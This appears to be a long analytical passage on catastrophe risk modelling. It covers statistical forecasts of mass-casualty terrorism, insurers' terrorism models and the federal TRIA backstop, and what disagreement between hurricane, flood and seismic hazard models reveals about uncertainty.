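Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of at least one attack as deadly as the September 11 attack in New York during 2012–2021. The yearly number of deadly attacks had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, so they calculated the chance for three possible future rates of deadly attacks.

| Distribution | 400 deadly attacks a year | 2,000 a year | 10,000 a year |
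|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 4% | 19% | 64% |

The rate of attacks affects the forecast more than the choice of distribution does. Mohler modelled the rate itself and expected between 1,000 and 3,000 attacks with ten or more deaths over the decade. He considered the middle column the most likely of the three because it assumes about 1,650.

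The number of attacks did rise. Miller (2015), in *Overview: Terrorism in 2014*, counted more than 16,800 in the Global Terrorism Database for 2014. If about 39% killed someone, as in that database up to 2007, about 6,600 attacks were deadly that year. The RAND database would have listed fewer because its definition is narrower, so the forecast's middle rate may have been about right or too low.

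The rate of very deadly attacks also changed quickly from year to year. According to US State Department figures in Security Magazine's *Report Finds 35% Rise in Global Terror Attacks in 2014* (2015), 20 attacks killed more than 100 people in 2014, compared with two in 2013. If the attacks were independent and the underlying rate was the same in both years, the chance of a split this uneven would be about 1 in 8,000.

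No attack in the decade killed as many as 2,749 people. The deadliest was probably the Islamic State's massacre of unarmed Iraqi military personnel from Camp Speicher in June 2014, which killed an estimated 1,700, according to The Washington Institute's *Putting the Hamas Massacre, and Hamas Denials, in Context*.

A decade without such an attack is weak evidence about which distribution is right. At the middle rate, such a decade had a 54% chance under the power law and an 81% chance under the log-normal. If the three distributions had seemed equally likely beforehand, the power law's probability would fall from 33% to 26% and the log-normal's would rise to 40%. Under the power law, the chance of going without such an attack falls below 5% only after five decades. At 10,000 attacks a year, a single decade without one would be much stronger evidence, lowering the power law's probability to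 about 10%. To interpret the outcome, we therefore need to count attacks by the forecast's own definition.

### The attack of 7 October 2023

The Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 killed about 1,200 people. It came after the forecast period and was less than half as deadly as the New York attack, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the forecast, but it can help test the power law at a lower death toll. At the middle rate, the power law predicts about 2.4 attacks with 1,200 or more deaths from 2012 to 2023. There were two if we count Camp Speicher and 7 October. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the cut-off of 1,200 comes from one of the attacks being counted.

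The count also depends on what qualifies as terrorism. *Hamas's October 7 Attack*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, ranks 7 October as the third-deadliest terrorist attack since 1970, but only after excluding attacks on military targets, genocidal massacres and guerrilla fighting. Vision of Humanity's *Deadliest terror groups in 2024* calls it the deadliest since 11 September, which excludes the 1,700 deaths at Camp Speicher. The news site CounterVortex reported that in 2015 the State Department had described the killing of 670 prisoners in Mosul as the deadliest since 11 September. The GTD series used in Our World in Data's *Terrorism deaths* (2023) ends in 2021, so researchers have to combine databases with different rules to extend the comparison.

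The death toll of the September 11 attack in New York depends on whether the strikes on the two towers count as one attack or two. According to The Washington Institute, the Global Terrorism Database (GTD) attributes 1,385 deaths to the plane that hit the south tower. If the strikes count separately, no attack in the record has killed 2,749 people, the combined toll.

### Newer tail estimates

Later researchers have tried to relax the assumptions that the critics questioned. *Spatio-temporal extreme event modeling of terror insurgencies* (2021) adds the location of attacks to an extreme-value model based on the GTD. The paper found that there were too few data for the United States and Britain to do this kind of analysis, so a global tail estimate can't simply be broken down into national ones.

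Ross and Markwick (2026), in *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process*, allowed for clustering by using a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. They applied it to daily deaths from terrorism worldwide, using RAND data from 1968 to 2009, and described the sizes of the worst 5% of days with a generalized Pareto distribution. They fitted the model without the last five years of data, then predicted how far the deadliest day in those years would exceed the threshold for the worst 5%. The median prediction was 635 deaths, with a 90% interval of 194 to 2,464, and the actual figure was 484.

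The prediction was correct, but the top of the interval is almost 13 times the bottom, so many different models would have passed. The estimated tail was heavy, with no upper limit, whereas Reich and Porter had found a light tail at their highest threshold. One likely reason is that Ross and Markwick kept 11 September 2001 in the data. Their starting assumptions can't explain the heavy tail, because those assumptions favoured a tail much lighter than that of a power law with an exponent of 2.4.

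Their results also bear on the dispute about independence. A more flexible model of how attacks cluster in time improved the predictions for terrorism somewhat, but letting typical sizes differ between clusters made almost no difference. The number of large attacks therefore seems to change much more than their relative sizes. This gives some support to using one distribution of sizes for the whole period, but forecasters would still have to predict the number of attacks.

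## Terrorism models used by insurers and governments

Statistical estimates of mass-casualty attacks describe terrorism worldwide, but an insurer needs to know which of its buildings attackers might choose and what the damage would cost. After 11 September 2001, catastrophe modellers began simulating attacks on individual targets, much as they already simulated hurricanes and earthquakes.

### Insurance after 11 September and the federal backstop

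Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, commercial policies in the United States typically covered terrorism at no extra charge. *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* (Webel, 2025) reports that the attacks cost insurers about $60 billion in today's money, roughly four times the combined property losses from the rest of the 20 largest terrorist attacks. *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models* (Mitchell and Silke, 2023) reports that nobody had modelled how much insured value was concentrated in central Manhattan. After the attacks, terrorism cover soon became hard to find at almost any price, which threatened construction because lenders often require it.

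Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. The act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses, and in return the government shares their largest losses. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) gives the terms for 2025. The government pays nothing until the industry's losses for the year pass $200 million. Each insurer then pays a deductible of 20% of its eligible premiums from the previous year, and the government pays 80% of its losses above that. Once total losses reach $100 billion, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes anything more.

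An insurer with $1 billion in eligible premiums pays the first $200 million of its losses from an attack, which is its deductible, and a fifth of the rest. It therefore pays $300 million on a $700 million loss and $500 million on a $1.7 billion loss. Because it pays only $200 million more when the loss is $1 billion larger, a mistake about the severity tail affects its premiums much less than a mistake about how often attacks reach the deductible. Most commercial policies also exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological damage. The government can recover its payments afterwards through a surcharge on commercial policies.

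The program has never paid a claim, and insurers collected about $68 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2023. One attack as costly as those of 11 September would have used up most of that money, so this record doesn't show that the premiums were too high.

Under current law, the program expires at the end of 2027. The House of Representatives passed an extension in June 2026, and the Senate passed a different one on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). On 8 December the House accepted the Senate's bill, which extends the program until 2034, and sent it to the president to sign (Hemenway, 2026, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*).

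### From a target list to an expected loss

A terrorism model starts with a list of potential targets and a list of attack types. Each feasible pairing, such as a two-ton truck bomb outside a particular office tower, is one scenario. The model sold by Risk Management Solutions (RMS) had more than 90,000 scenarios, built from 9,800 targets and 35 attack types, when the firm described it in *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk*.

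Next, the modellers decide how likely each scenario is compared with the others. RMS multiplies three factors, which are the likelihoods that attackers choose the city, the type of target and the weapon. A city's factor depends on its population, its economic importance and any known intent to attack it. A weapon's factor depends on how often terrorists have used it, how hard it is to build and how often the authorities stop such attacks.

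These choices have some data behind them. Ulrich (2006), in *Terrorism Threats and the Insurance Market*, told Congress that RMS had catalogued about 1,000 attacks worldwide since September 2001 that were at least as large as a car bomb. About 45% of the jihadist attacks struck a country's political or economic capital. This supports putting much of the American risk in New York and Washington, if attackers in the United States choose cities as attackers elsewhere do.

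The relative likelihoods add up to 1, so the modellers also need an overall frequency. They estimate how many attacks terrorists will attempt each year and what share of them the authorities will stop. Suppose the overall frequency is 0.49 large attacks a year, and that 40% of them strike New York, 10% of those hit a certain type of building, 5% of those hit one particular tower, and 20% of those involve a truck bomb. The yearly rate of this scenario is

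0.49 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0002,

or about 1 in 5,100 years. If the damage and the policy terms give an insured loss of $300 million, the scenario adds about $59,000 to the average annual loss. All the factors except the frequency are invented, but the example shows how each judgment passes directly into the premium.

Insurers also use two checks that don't require estimating the probability of an attack. They limit the total value they insure in a small area, for example to $500 million within 400 metres. They also choose a benchmark attack, such as a two-ton bomb, and make sure that it could not cost them more than a set amount anywhere in the country. Ulrich recommended using these checks alongside the probabilistic model. Together they give an insurer some protection even if the estimated frequency of attacks is badly wrong.

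### Three commercial models compared

Mitchell and Silke compared the three models that insurers commonly use: Guy Carpenter's Sunstone, the RMS model and AIR Worldwide's Touchstone. Mitchell works for Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker, but they criticise Sunstone as freely as the other two models.

| | Sunstone | RMS | Touchstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | About 1.3 million | About 7,000 | About 300,000 |
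| Coverage of the probabilistic model | 241 countries | Major cities in 7 countries | United States |
| Bomb sizes (TNT equivalent) | Under 25 to 10,000 kg | 272 to 10,000 kg | 226 to 23,000 kg |
| Shootings and truck rammings | Yes | No | No |
| Damage depends on building type | No | Yes | Yes |

The models also differ in how they use past attacks. Sunstone counts an attack from the last five years as 0.65, one from five to ten years ago as 0.25, one from 10 to 25 years ago as 0.08, and an older one as 0.02. If a region has had two small bombings of police stations, one recent and one decades old, the raw frequency for that combination is 0.67. The modellers then scale these figures to the region's total number of attacks in the latest year, and experts can adjust each one by up to 20% in either direction.

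These steps can change an estimate even when nothing has happened. An attack loses more than 60% of its weight on its fifth anniversary, even if the group behind it has not weakened. The experts' 20% adjustment is too small to offset this loss. Under the same rule, the weight of the September 11 attacks fell by three-quarters in September 2026. Mitchell and Silke call Sunstone's approach to probabilities "simplistic and somewhat arbitrary".

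RMS also uses the history of each attack type, but it takes into account how difficult an attack is and how often the authorities stop it. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, which have little history, it uses an event tree. AIR relies more on experts from the FBI, the CIA and the departments of defense and energy. For each type of group and weapon, the experts break a plot into steps and estimate the resources, skill, time and chance of success for each step. AIR then combines their opinions by the Delphi method, in which experts typically revise their estimates after seeing each other's.

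Mitchell and Silke conclude that these differences lead to significantly different projected losses. They give no figures for the gap because they compared the models' technical documents and did not run the models on the same portfolio. The documents also date from different years, with the RMS one from 2012.

Still, the direction of some differences is easy to work out. A chain of small-town shops would have an expected loss in Sunstone but probably none in the RMS model, which has targets only in major cities. Leaving out shootings and small bombs hardly matters for a reinsurer that pays only after very large losses, but it could matter a great deal for an insurer that pays the first claims.

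Each model's developers also choose the largest attack to include, and Mitchell and Silke found these choices difficult to justify. RMS simulates anthrax releases of up to 75 kg, while Touchstone stops at 1 kg. RMS calculates that in Philadelphia, a 75 kg release would cost $216 billion and a 1 kg release would cost $44 billion. But Touchstone includes nuclear explosions of up to 50 kilotons, ten times the RMS maximum.

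### Blast damage and attack frequency

Engineers can test the damage calculations by setting off explosives, measuring the pressure and comparing calculated damage with real bombings. In *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA*, written for RMS, Woo (2005) argues that once the modeller has specified the weapon and the target, estimating the loss is a technical problem like those in natural catastrophe modelling. In 2003, for example, an 800-pound car bomb exploded about 25 metres short of the entrance to the Marriott Hotel in Jakarta. Blast models suggested that the damage would have cost one and a half times as much if the bomb had exploded at the entrance.

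Such tests could also settle some of the disagreements between vendors. Sunstone draws rings around the explosion and gives every building in a ring the same percentage loss, whatever its height or construction. Touchstone accounts for a building's construction and how densely built-up the surrounding city is. Data from past bombings could show how much accuracy the simpler method loses. Sunstone and Touchstone also assume almost no wind during a chemical attack, to maximise the impact around the release point, while RMS warns that wind can greatly enlarge the affected area. Scientists can study the effect of wind without waiting for an attack.

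The frequency of attacks is much harder to check. In July 2012 RMS cut its estimate of planned large attacks in the United States from four a year to three. Guy Carpenter's *RMS Global Probabilistic Terrorism Model* reports that this lowered the modelled frequency of attacks from 0.61 to 0.49 a year and the average annual loss by 19%. Because RMS changed nothing else, every insurer's expected loss from American attacks fell by the same percentage.

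RMS based the change on consultation with a panel of experts and a study of ten years of arrests and thwarted plots. In the decade after 2001, about 30 major plots led to convictions, which fits a rate of three a year. But a count of convictions leaves out plots that the authorities disrupted in secret. It also includes plots by amateurs who might never have managed a large attack, and RMS says that many of the plotters had "more enthusiasm than skill".

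The number of plots that got past the authorities provides a rough test. For 2002 to 2011, RMS lists two in the United States: the attempt to blow up an airliner in December 2009 and the Times Square car bomb of May 2010. Both bombs failed, but if we count them as attacks and assume that attacks are independent, the chance of two or fewer in ten years is 6% at the old frequency and 13% at the new one. This slightly favours the cut, but two attacks in ten years are compatible with any frequency from about 0.04 to 0.63 a year. The average loss is proportional to the frequency, so it is uncertain by the same factor of about 18, which is far larger than the 19% correction.

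No attack in the decade caused large losses. If we count only such attacks, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on their frequency at 0.30 a year, below both of RMS's figures. RMS reports that its frequency closely matches the record after "allowing for near misses". Including near misses is a sensible way to get more information from a decade without large losses, but the match depends on how many of the failed plots are judged to have been capable of succeeding.

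RMS also offers estimates for periods of reduced and increased risk, which were 0.36 and 0.55 attacks a year after the update. The old standard estimate, 0.61, was higher than the new estimate for increased risk. An insurer that tested its finances against all three new estimates would not have tested a rate as high as the one RMS had considered most realistic until that summer.

### RAND's test of robust estimates

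Governments face the same uncertainty when they decide which cities to protect. In 2004 the US Department of Homeland Security gave $675 million to the 50 urban areas it considered at highest risk. *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (Willis, Morral and colleagues at RAND, 2005) proposed a way to divide such money when nobody knows which risk estimate is right. Its method was to look for the estimate that would lead to the "least egregious errors" across many possible futures, even if it was not the best for any one of them.

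They took the deaths that the RMS model predicted for each city under its standard, increased and reduced outlooks, and chose the single set of city shares that minimised the sum of the squared underestimates across all cities and outlooks. Suppose one outlook divides the risk between two cities 80–20 and another divides it 50–50. The method gives shares of 65% and 35%, so neither city's share is more than 15 percentage points too low, whichever outlook is right. If the government followed the first outlook and the second was right, the second city's share would be 30 points too low.

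To test the result, the RAND researchers simulated cases in which the true risk differed from RMS's estimates by up to a factor of ten. They compared their shares with two simpler measures, population and density-weighted population. Their shares produced the smallest underestimates overall. Density-weighted population came fairly close, while population alone was little better than random guessing.

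The test favoured the researchers' method because it simulated risks by varying the same RMS estimates they had used to calculate the shares. The three outlooks also came from one vendor, so they relied on the same target list and the same assumptions about what terrorists want. The RAND centre that produced the study had close ties to RMS, whose chief executive sat on the centre's advisory board. Density-weighted population performed well, which is more reassuring because anyone can calculate it without a terrorism model. But it can't show how risk would change after new intelligence or better security. The researchers recommended models of individual attacks for that purpose.

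The method also works better for dividing a grant among cities than for setting a premium. If the estimated frequency of attacks is ten times too high everywhere, each city's share of the grant stays the same, but every insurer's expected loss is ten times too high.

### Attackers who choose softer targets

Terrorists, unlike storms, can respond to defences. Woo uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions by opponents who respond to each other, to argue that if a target becomes too hard to attack, terrorists will switch to a softer one that still serves their aims. This applies even if they don't share other people's values, as long as they choose consistently between the options they see.

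The United States spent several hundred million dollars to protect its embassies after the 1998 bombings in Kenya and Tanzania. In November 2003, terrorists scouted a well-protected American diplomatic mission but bombed the British consulate and a bank in Istanbul instead. In March 2004, others bombed commuter trains in Madrid. These cases fit the theory, but Woo chose them after they happened, and almost any attack on a poorly protected place would fit it. A stronger test would be to predict, before a new security measure takes effect, which kinds of target attackers will turn to next.

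Fixed attack probabilities are misleading because attackers can substitute one target for another. Suppose a bomb would cause $100 million in damage at an office tower, with a 50% chance of success, and $60 million at a nearby hotel, with a 70% chance. The expected damage is $50 million at the tower and $42 million at the hotel, so an attacker who wants to maximize it chooses the tower. New barriers then cut the chance of success at the tower to 30%. A model that still assumes an attack on the tower gives an expected loss of $30 million, a fall of 40%. But the attacker switches to the hotel, so the expected loss falls by only 16%, to $42 million. The barriers at the tower have greatly increased the risk to the hotel's insurer.

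### The review of the bioterrorism assessment

The National Academies raised this problem in a 2008 review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change*. In 2006, the department had used a long event tree to assess the risk from 28 biological agents. Some branches represented terrorists' decisions, such as which agent to use, and experts supplied a probability for each.

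The reviewers found mathematical and statistical mistakes, and models far more detailed than the data could support. They also objected to treating terrorists' decisions like chance events. They urged the department to explore models in which intelligent adversaries choose whatever best serves their goals, and recommended that it not base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults.

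The department kept the event tree and produced updated assessments in 2008 and 2010. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, who included a department official, defended the use of probabilities for terrorists' choices. A defender is uncertain about what an attacker will do, and a probability is a reasonable way to express that uncertainty. Game-theoretic models also rely on uncertain assumptions about what terrorists want and know.

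The argument for fixed probabilities works for a forecast of what terrorists will do if defences stay the same, but it is much weaker when the government uses the forecast to choose between defences. If officials stockpile a vaccine against one biological agent, terrorists who learn of it may choose another, and an event tree with fixed probabilities will then overstate the stockpile's benefit. Analysts would have to re-estimate the probabilities of terrorists' choices for each defence they consider.

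### Counter-terrorism as a control process

RMS replies to such criticism that it models terrorists' strategy and leaves their tactics to the police. It assumes that terrorists try to cause as much loss as security allows, and it does not try to predict the time or place of an attack. The firm calls terrorism a "control process" because governments limit how many attacks succeed. Governments also tighten security after each successful attack, so several large attacks at different times in one year are very unlikely. Governments have no such control over hurricanes, four of which struck Florida in 2004.

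Large plots are also harder to keep secret. If each participant independently has a 10% chance of giving the plot away, a two-person plot stays secret 81% of the time and a ten-person plot 35% of the time. RMS therefore makes the chance of discovery rise with the number of people involved, which lowers the estimated frequency of the most elaborate attacks. Modellers can compare this mechanism with records of foiled and successful plots, an advantage over extrapolating from death tolls alone.

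Ulrich concluded from this control that the frequency of successful attacks was less uncertain than that of hurricane landfalls. This confuses variation from year to year with uncertainty about the average. Good security may keep the number of attacks low and steady, but analysts can still be badly wrong about the average, as the range from 0.04 to 0.63 a year suggests. Ulrich also told Congress that secret data on foiled plots would improve the estimates, which is hard to reconcile with great confidence in the frequency.

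RMS accepts that its argument does not apply in countries with weak counter-terrorism forces, such as Pakistan, where it says modellers can model the risk to insurers only at a few heavily guarded properties. Sunstone nevertheless gives probabilities for most of the world. Even in the United States, RMS says, a catastrophic terrorism loss would require a gross failure of counter-terrorism. No such failure occurred in the decade of arrests and convictions that RMS used to set the frequency, so those data mostly show how well counter-terrorism works against ordinary plots.

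## What disagreement between rival models measures

Researchers have not compared the three main terrorism models by running them on the same properties, but hurricane modellers have done this with theirs. *Cat Modeling Uncertainty* (Hayes, 2011) gives results for a test portfolio from 1996, for which four models put the loss with a 1% yearly chance at $31 million, $38 million, $40 million and $57 million.

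The mean is $41.5 million and the range is $26 million. To compare disagreement across portfolios of different sizes, analysts use the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The four estimates differ from the mean by −10.5, −3.5, −1.5 and 15.5, and the squares of these differences add up to 365. The standard deviation is therefore

√(365 / 3) ≈ 11.0,

and the coefficient of variation is 11.0 / 41.5, or about 0.27. One model accounts for much of this. Without the $57 million estimate the figure would be 0.13, but the true loss would be just as uncertain.

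The modellers learned from many of the same storms, so their estimates may all be wrong in the same direction. The standard deviation of $11 million is therefore not a reliable error bar for the estimated loss of $41.5 million. It would be a reasonable one if the estimates were four independent measurements, whose errors tend to cancel out.

### Seven hurricane models in Florida

Heitfield found similar disagreement among the seven models that Florida had approved in 2021. The coefficient of variation averaged 0.31 across ZIP codes and ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. Although all seven models use the same storm records, some developers gave less weight to older storms because they thought the climate had changed. The risk also falls steeply from the coast inland in some models and gradually in others.

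Heitfield then compared dispersion with home insurance premiums in 560 ZIP codes, where about three-quarters of Floridians live. Several vendors had updated their models between 2019 and 2021, so dispersion also changed within ZIP codes. After allowing for expected losses, house prices and other differences, Heitfield estimated that a typical homeowner would have saved $50 to $90 a year if dispersion had been 10% lower in 2021. The lower figure is safer because it relies only on changes within ZIP codes, and ZIP codes differ from one another in many ways that the data do not cover.

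Heitfield offers two explanations. Insurers may be averse to ambiguity, so an insurer that does not know which model is right may charge as if the most pessimistic one were. Insurers may also cherry-pick the model that best supports their request to the regulator. An insurer that wants a higher premium would then choose the model with the highest losses.

Suppose three approved models estimate the expected loss on a house at $1,000, $1,200 and $1,500 a year, and the regulator allows premiums up to 25% above the expected loss. An insurer can justify a premium of $1,875 with the highest estimate but only $1,250 with the lowest. If a vendor then raised the highest estimate to $2,000, an insurer could justify $2,500 even if it did not believe the new estimate.

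Heitfield could not tell from the data which explanation was right. The answer matters for policy because regulators could stop cherry picking by requiring insurers to use a blend of the approved models. If insurers instead dislike ambiguity, regulators can do little except encourage better models.

### Two modellers and 83 million homes

Amornsiripanitch and colleagues, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, compared estimates from CoreLogic and First Street for about 83 million American homes. The overall estimates were close: the average yearly loss from flood, hurricane wind and wildfire was $256 per home in CoreLogic's model and $308 in First Street's. For individual homes, however, the estimates differed by $322 on average. That is more than half of $564, the largest average difference possible with those two averages, which would occur only if no home faced a loss in both models.

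The median difference was only $23, but for 1% of homes it was about $5,600 or more. The correlations measure how closely the two modellers agreed about which places face more risk.

| Level of comparison | Flood | Wildfire | Hurricane wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual homes | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Census tract averages | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| County averages | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

Averaging over tracts or counties did not reduce the disagreement much. It helped somewhat for flood and wildfire, but the modellers still often disagreed about which counties face the greatest risk from either. The two models might therefore give similar totals for an insurer with customers all over the country but very different totals for one that operates in a few counties.

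The team also examined 9.5 million insurance policies to see whether insurers charge for this uncertainty. They left out flood, which standard home insurance does not cover. Premiums were slightly lower where the modellers disagreed more, not higher as one would expect if insurers charged for the disagreement. This is probably because insurers follow CoreLogic and mostly ignore First Street. Premiums were almost ten times more sensitive to CoreLogic's estimates than to First Street's. For the same average risk, they were about 1.8% higher where CoreLogic's estimate was clearly higher and 1.4% lower where First Street's was.

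This result and the Florida one can both be right, because the two studies measured different things. Heitfield used models that insurers could submit to the regulator. First Street was not on Florida's list of approved hurricane models in 2025, and an insurer has little reason to charge for disagreement with a model it doesn't use. The Philadelphia team also compared homes within the same ZIP code. If insurers charge everyone in an uncertain ZIP code a little more, Heitfield's comparison would detect it but the Philadelphia one would not.

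The two studies also measure disagreement differently. Heitfield divided it by the average estimate, and the Philadelphia team did not. The average difference was about 1.1 times the average estimated loss in the fifth of census tracts with the largest absolute differences, and 1.7 times in the fifth with the smallest, so a place can rank high on one measure and low on the other. Both findings may well be right, and together they suggest that disagreement affects premiums only when it involves models that insurers use.

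### Two estimates of earthquake hazard at eastern reactors

In the 1980s nuclear regulators faced a much larger disagreement. The US Geological Survey had advised the NRC that an earthquake like the 1886 one in Charleston, South Carolina, might happen elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated the hazard at 69 reactor sites for the NRC, and EPRI did the same at most of these sites for the utilities.

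A National Research Council panel later reported that the two studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order, but that Livermore's mean hazard was consistently higher, sometimes by orders of magnitude. The medians were closer, because a few very high estimates raise a mean much more than a median. If four experts put the yearly chance of strong shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000, the median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 4,800, which is not what any of the five believes.

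The Department of Energy's *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11 1991* records concern that one expert's ground-motion model could dominate Livermore's highest hazard curves, particularly at rock sites. It also records the opposite concern about EPRI, which may have underestimated the uncertainty in how shaking weakens with distance.

In 1987 Livermore's analysts traced the gap to three technical choices: the smallest earthquake each study counted, the ground-motion models, and a correction for local ground conditions that only Livermore had applied. This explained the different answers but not why competent analysts had chosen such different inputs. Further work pointed to how the analysts had questioned the experts. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1994), Livermore did another study in 1992 with a revised method of questioning them. The mean estimates then differed by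 only small factors.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Implications of Updated Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Estimates* notes that Livermore's figures were still systematically higher for yearly probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The closer match also did not establish what the true hazard was. As *Implications of Updated Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Estimates in Central and Eastern United States* recounts, in 2005 NRC staff began examining what newer, higher estimates meant for eastern plants, and in 2012 the agency asked every US plant to re-evaluate its seismic hazard.

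### The SSHAC rules for expert judgment

In 1993 the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), under Robert Budnitz, to recommend how to carry out seismic hazard studies. The committee concluded in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) that the results of hazard studies differed mainly because of procedure rather than technical disagreements about earthquakes.

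Guidelines for seismic hazard analysis define four levels of study, from work by a single analyst or small team up to a formal panel of experts. Panel members may explain a favourite model, but their main job is to evaluate everyone's models and data. Each then estimates what the wider scientific community would believe if it had the same information. The experts only have to agree that the final probability distribution fairly represents the range of informed opinion, even if they still disagree about earthquakes.

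The panel's leader makes sure that the experts discuss their reasons before their numbers and can explain each other's arguments. This helps separate real disagreements from misunderstandings. After one of the committee's trial workshops, a participant said, "It is astonishing how much everyone now agrees."

Equal weights are appropriate only if the experts are equally credible, are either independent of one another or equally dependent on the same data and models, and are a fair sample of the scientific community. Budnitz and colleagues considered full independence "virtually impossible". In one earlier study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the scale could occur throughout the northwestern United States. Equal weighting on a panel of five would give this view 20%, whereas the committee's approach would give it 1% if only one seismologist in a hundred held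 it.

This is a sensible way to stop one unsupported opinion from determining the mean, but it can't correct a mistake that most experts share. Before 2011, for example, a panel on Japanese earthquakes might have given little weight to a magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku. The rules offer some protection, because an unusual view counts as an outlier only if its supporter lacks solid data or reasoning. Under those rules, someone who cited the deposits from the tsunami of 869 should have got a hearing.

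The current version of the rules, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, dates from 2018 and draws on projects in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan. The three sponsors have also issued a joint model of where and how often eastern earthquakes occur, *Central and Eastern United States Seismic Source Characterization for Nuclear Facilities*. With a shared model, the regulator and the utilities have less to argue about, but they lose a chance to find mistakes by comparing separate models.

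### Errors that models share

Each model's estimate can be written as the true value, plus an error that all the models share, plus an error of its own. The shared error moves every estimate by the same amount, so it has no effect on the spread. If the shared error has a standard deviation of c, and the models' own errors are independent with a standard deviation of s, the average of n models has a typical error of

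√(c² + s²/n).

Suppose s is $11 million, as in the 1996 example, and c is $20 million. The typical error is then $22.8 million for a single model and $20.7 million for the average of four. Averaging even a thousand models would not bring the error below $20 million.

The short hurricane record is one source of error that the models share. Hayes cites an experiment by David Miller, who resampled the data to see how much a loss estimate depends on which storms happened to occur. The 90% interval ran from 50% to 250% of the original estimate. If the same percentages applied to the 1996 portfolio, the interval would run from about $21 million to $104 million, more than three times as wide as the range of the four models' estimates.

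Whatever the true loss on that portfolio, at least one of the four estimates must be off by $13 million or more, which is half the range. The average of the four could still be exactly right, and so could the model that a particular insurer uses.

The true loss can also fall outside the range of the models' estimates. *The Next Phase in Catastrophe Models and Modeling* (2012), by the reinsurance broker Willis Re, gives an example in which three models put an extreme industry loss at $100 billion, $125 billion and $150 billion, and warns that the true figure may be higher than all three. It also describes a case in which every model gives the same answer, yet insurers know no more about hurricanes than before.

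Models can also become more alike without new evidence. Florida publishes many of the vendors' results, so a vendor can see when its estimates stand out, and it then has more reason to look for a mistake than a vendor whose estimates match the others. If vendors look for mistakes mainly when they stand out, their estimates will converge even if the usual answer is wrong.

Vendors sometimes revise their models together. After the very active hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005, AIR, EQECAT and RMS all released models for the next five years. Clark (2009), a former head of AIR who by then ran her own consultancy, reports that the new models raised expected losses by 35–40%. AIR cut its increase to 16% the following year. The table uses figures from Clark's firm, as reported in Artemis' *Near term hurricane models overestimate losses, says Karen Clark & Co*.

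| | US insured hurricane losses, 2006–2010 | Multiple of actual losses |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term average | $50.0 billion | 3.3 |
| AIR | $60.4 billion | 4.0 |
| RMS | $67.2 billion | 4.4 |
| EQECAT | $68.2 billion | 4.5 |
| Actual | $15.2 billion | 1 |

The three estimates differed by at most $8 billion, but all were at least $45 billion above the actual losses. RMS replied, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2011), that its model gives an average yearly rate and does not predict the number of landfalls in a particular five-year period. The reply is fair, because a few very large losses raise the average and most short periods contain none of them. The unrevised long-term average was also far too high for those five years.

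The number of hurricanes that reached land, four from 2006 to 2008, is a slightly better test. Clark calculated that the long-term average implied 5.1 and the RMS increase implied about 7.2, although some of that increase came from stronger storms rather than more of them. If hurricanes arrive independently, the chance of four or fewer is 42% when 5.1 are expected and 16% when 7.2 are. That is weak evidence against the increase, and Clark warned that three years were too few for a definite conclusion. Still, the vendors' close agreement was no reason for extra confidence, because they had all responded to the same two seasons.

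### Vendors' estimates and actual hurricane losses

Vendors also estimate the insured loss from each hurricane around the time it strikes. Like the projection for Hurricane Andrew, these estimates mainly test the damage calculations, and the models have tended to err in the same direction. In 2011 ProgramBusiness reported an analysis by the reinsurance broker Aon Benfield, which found that models had consistently underestimated US hurricane losses over the previous decade, sometimes by a factor of two or more. However, they had overestimated the loss from Chile's 2010 earthquake.

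Hurricane Katrina in 2005 shows one reason for the low estimates. A manager at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, said in Claims Journal's *Lloyd’s Comments on Cat Models* (2006) that vendors' hurricane models were well established for wind but had limited ability to estimate flood losses. Flooding caused as much damage in New Orleans as the wind did. Comparing the models with one another would not have shown how much flood loss they all left out.

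The reinsurance broker JLT Re reviewed loss estimates for major hurricanes since 2004. According to Actuarial Post's *Performance of industry loss estimates under the microscope*, JLT Re found that the models did relatively well for wind storms with moderate losses but badly for Katrina, Ike and Sandy, where much of the loss came from causes outside the models. The range of estimates did not reliably narrow as a storm went on, so even a narrowing range would have been a poor guide to accuracy.

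Vendors later added many of the missing causes, and the results for 2017 were more mixed. Five days after Hurricane Irma struck Florida, AIR estimated US losses of $25–35 billion (Carrier Management, 2017). Business Insurance's *Cat loss estimate models being given more scrutiny* reports that neither AIR nor RMS underestimated Irma's total loss, although that total was still uncertain at the time.

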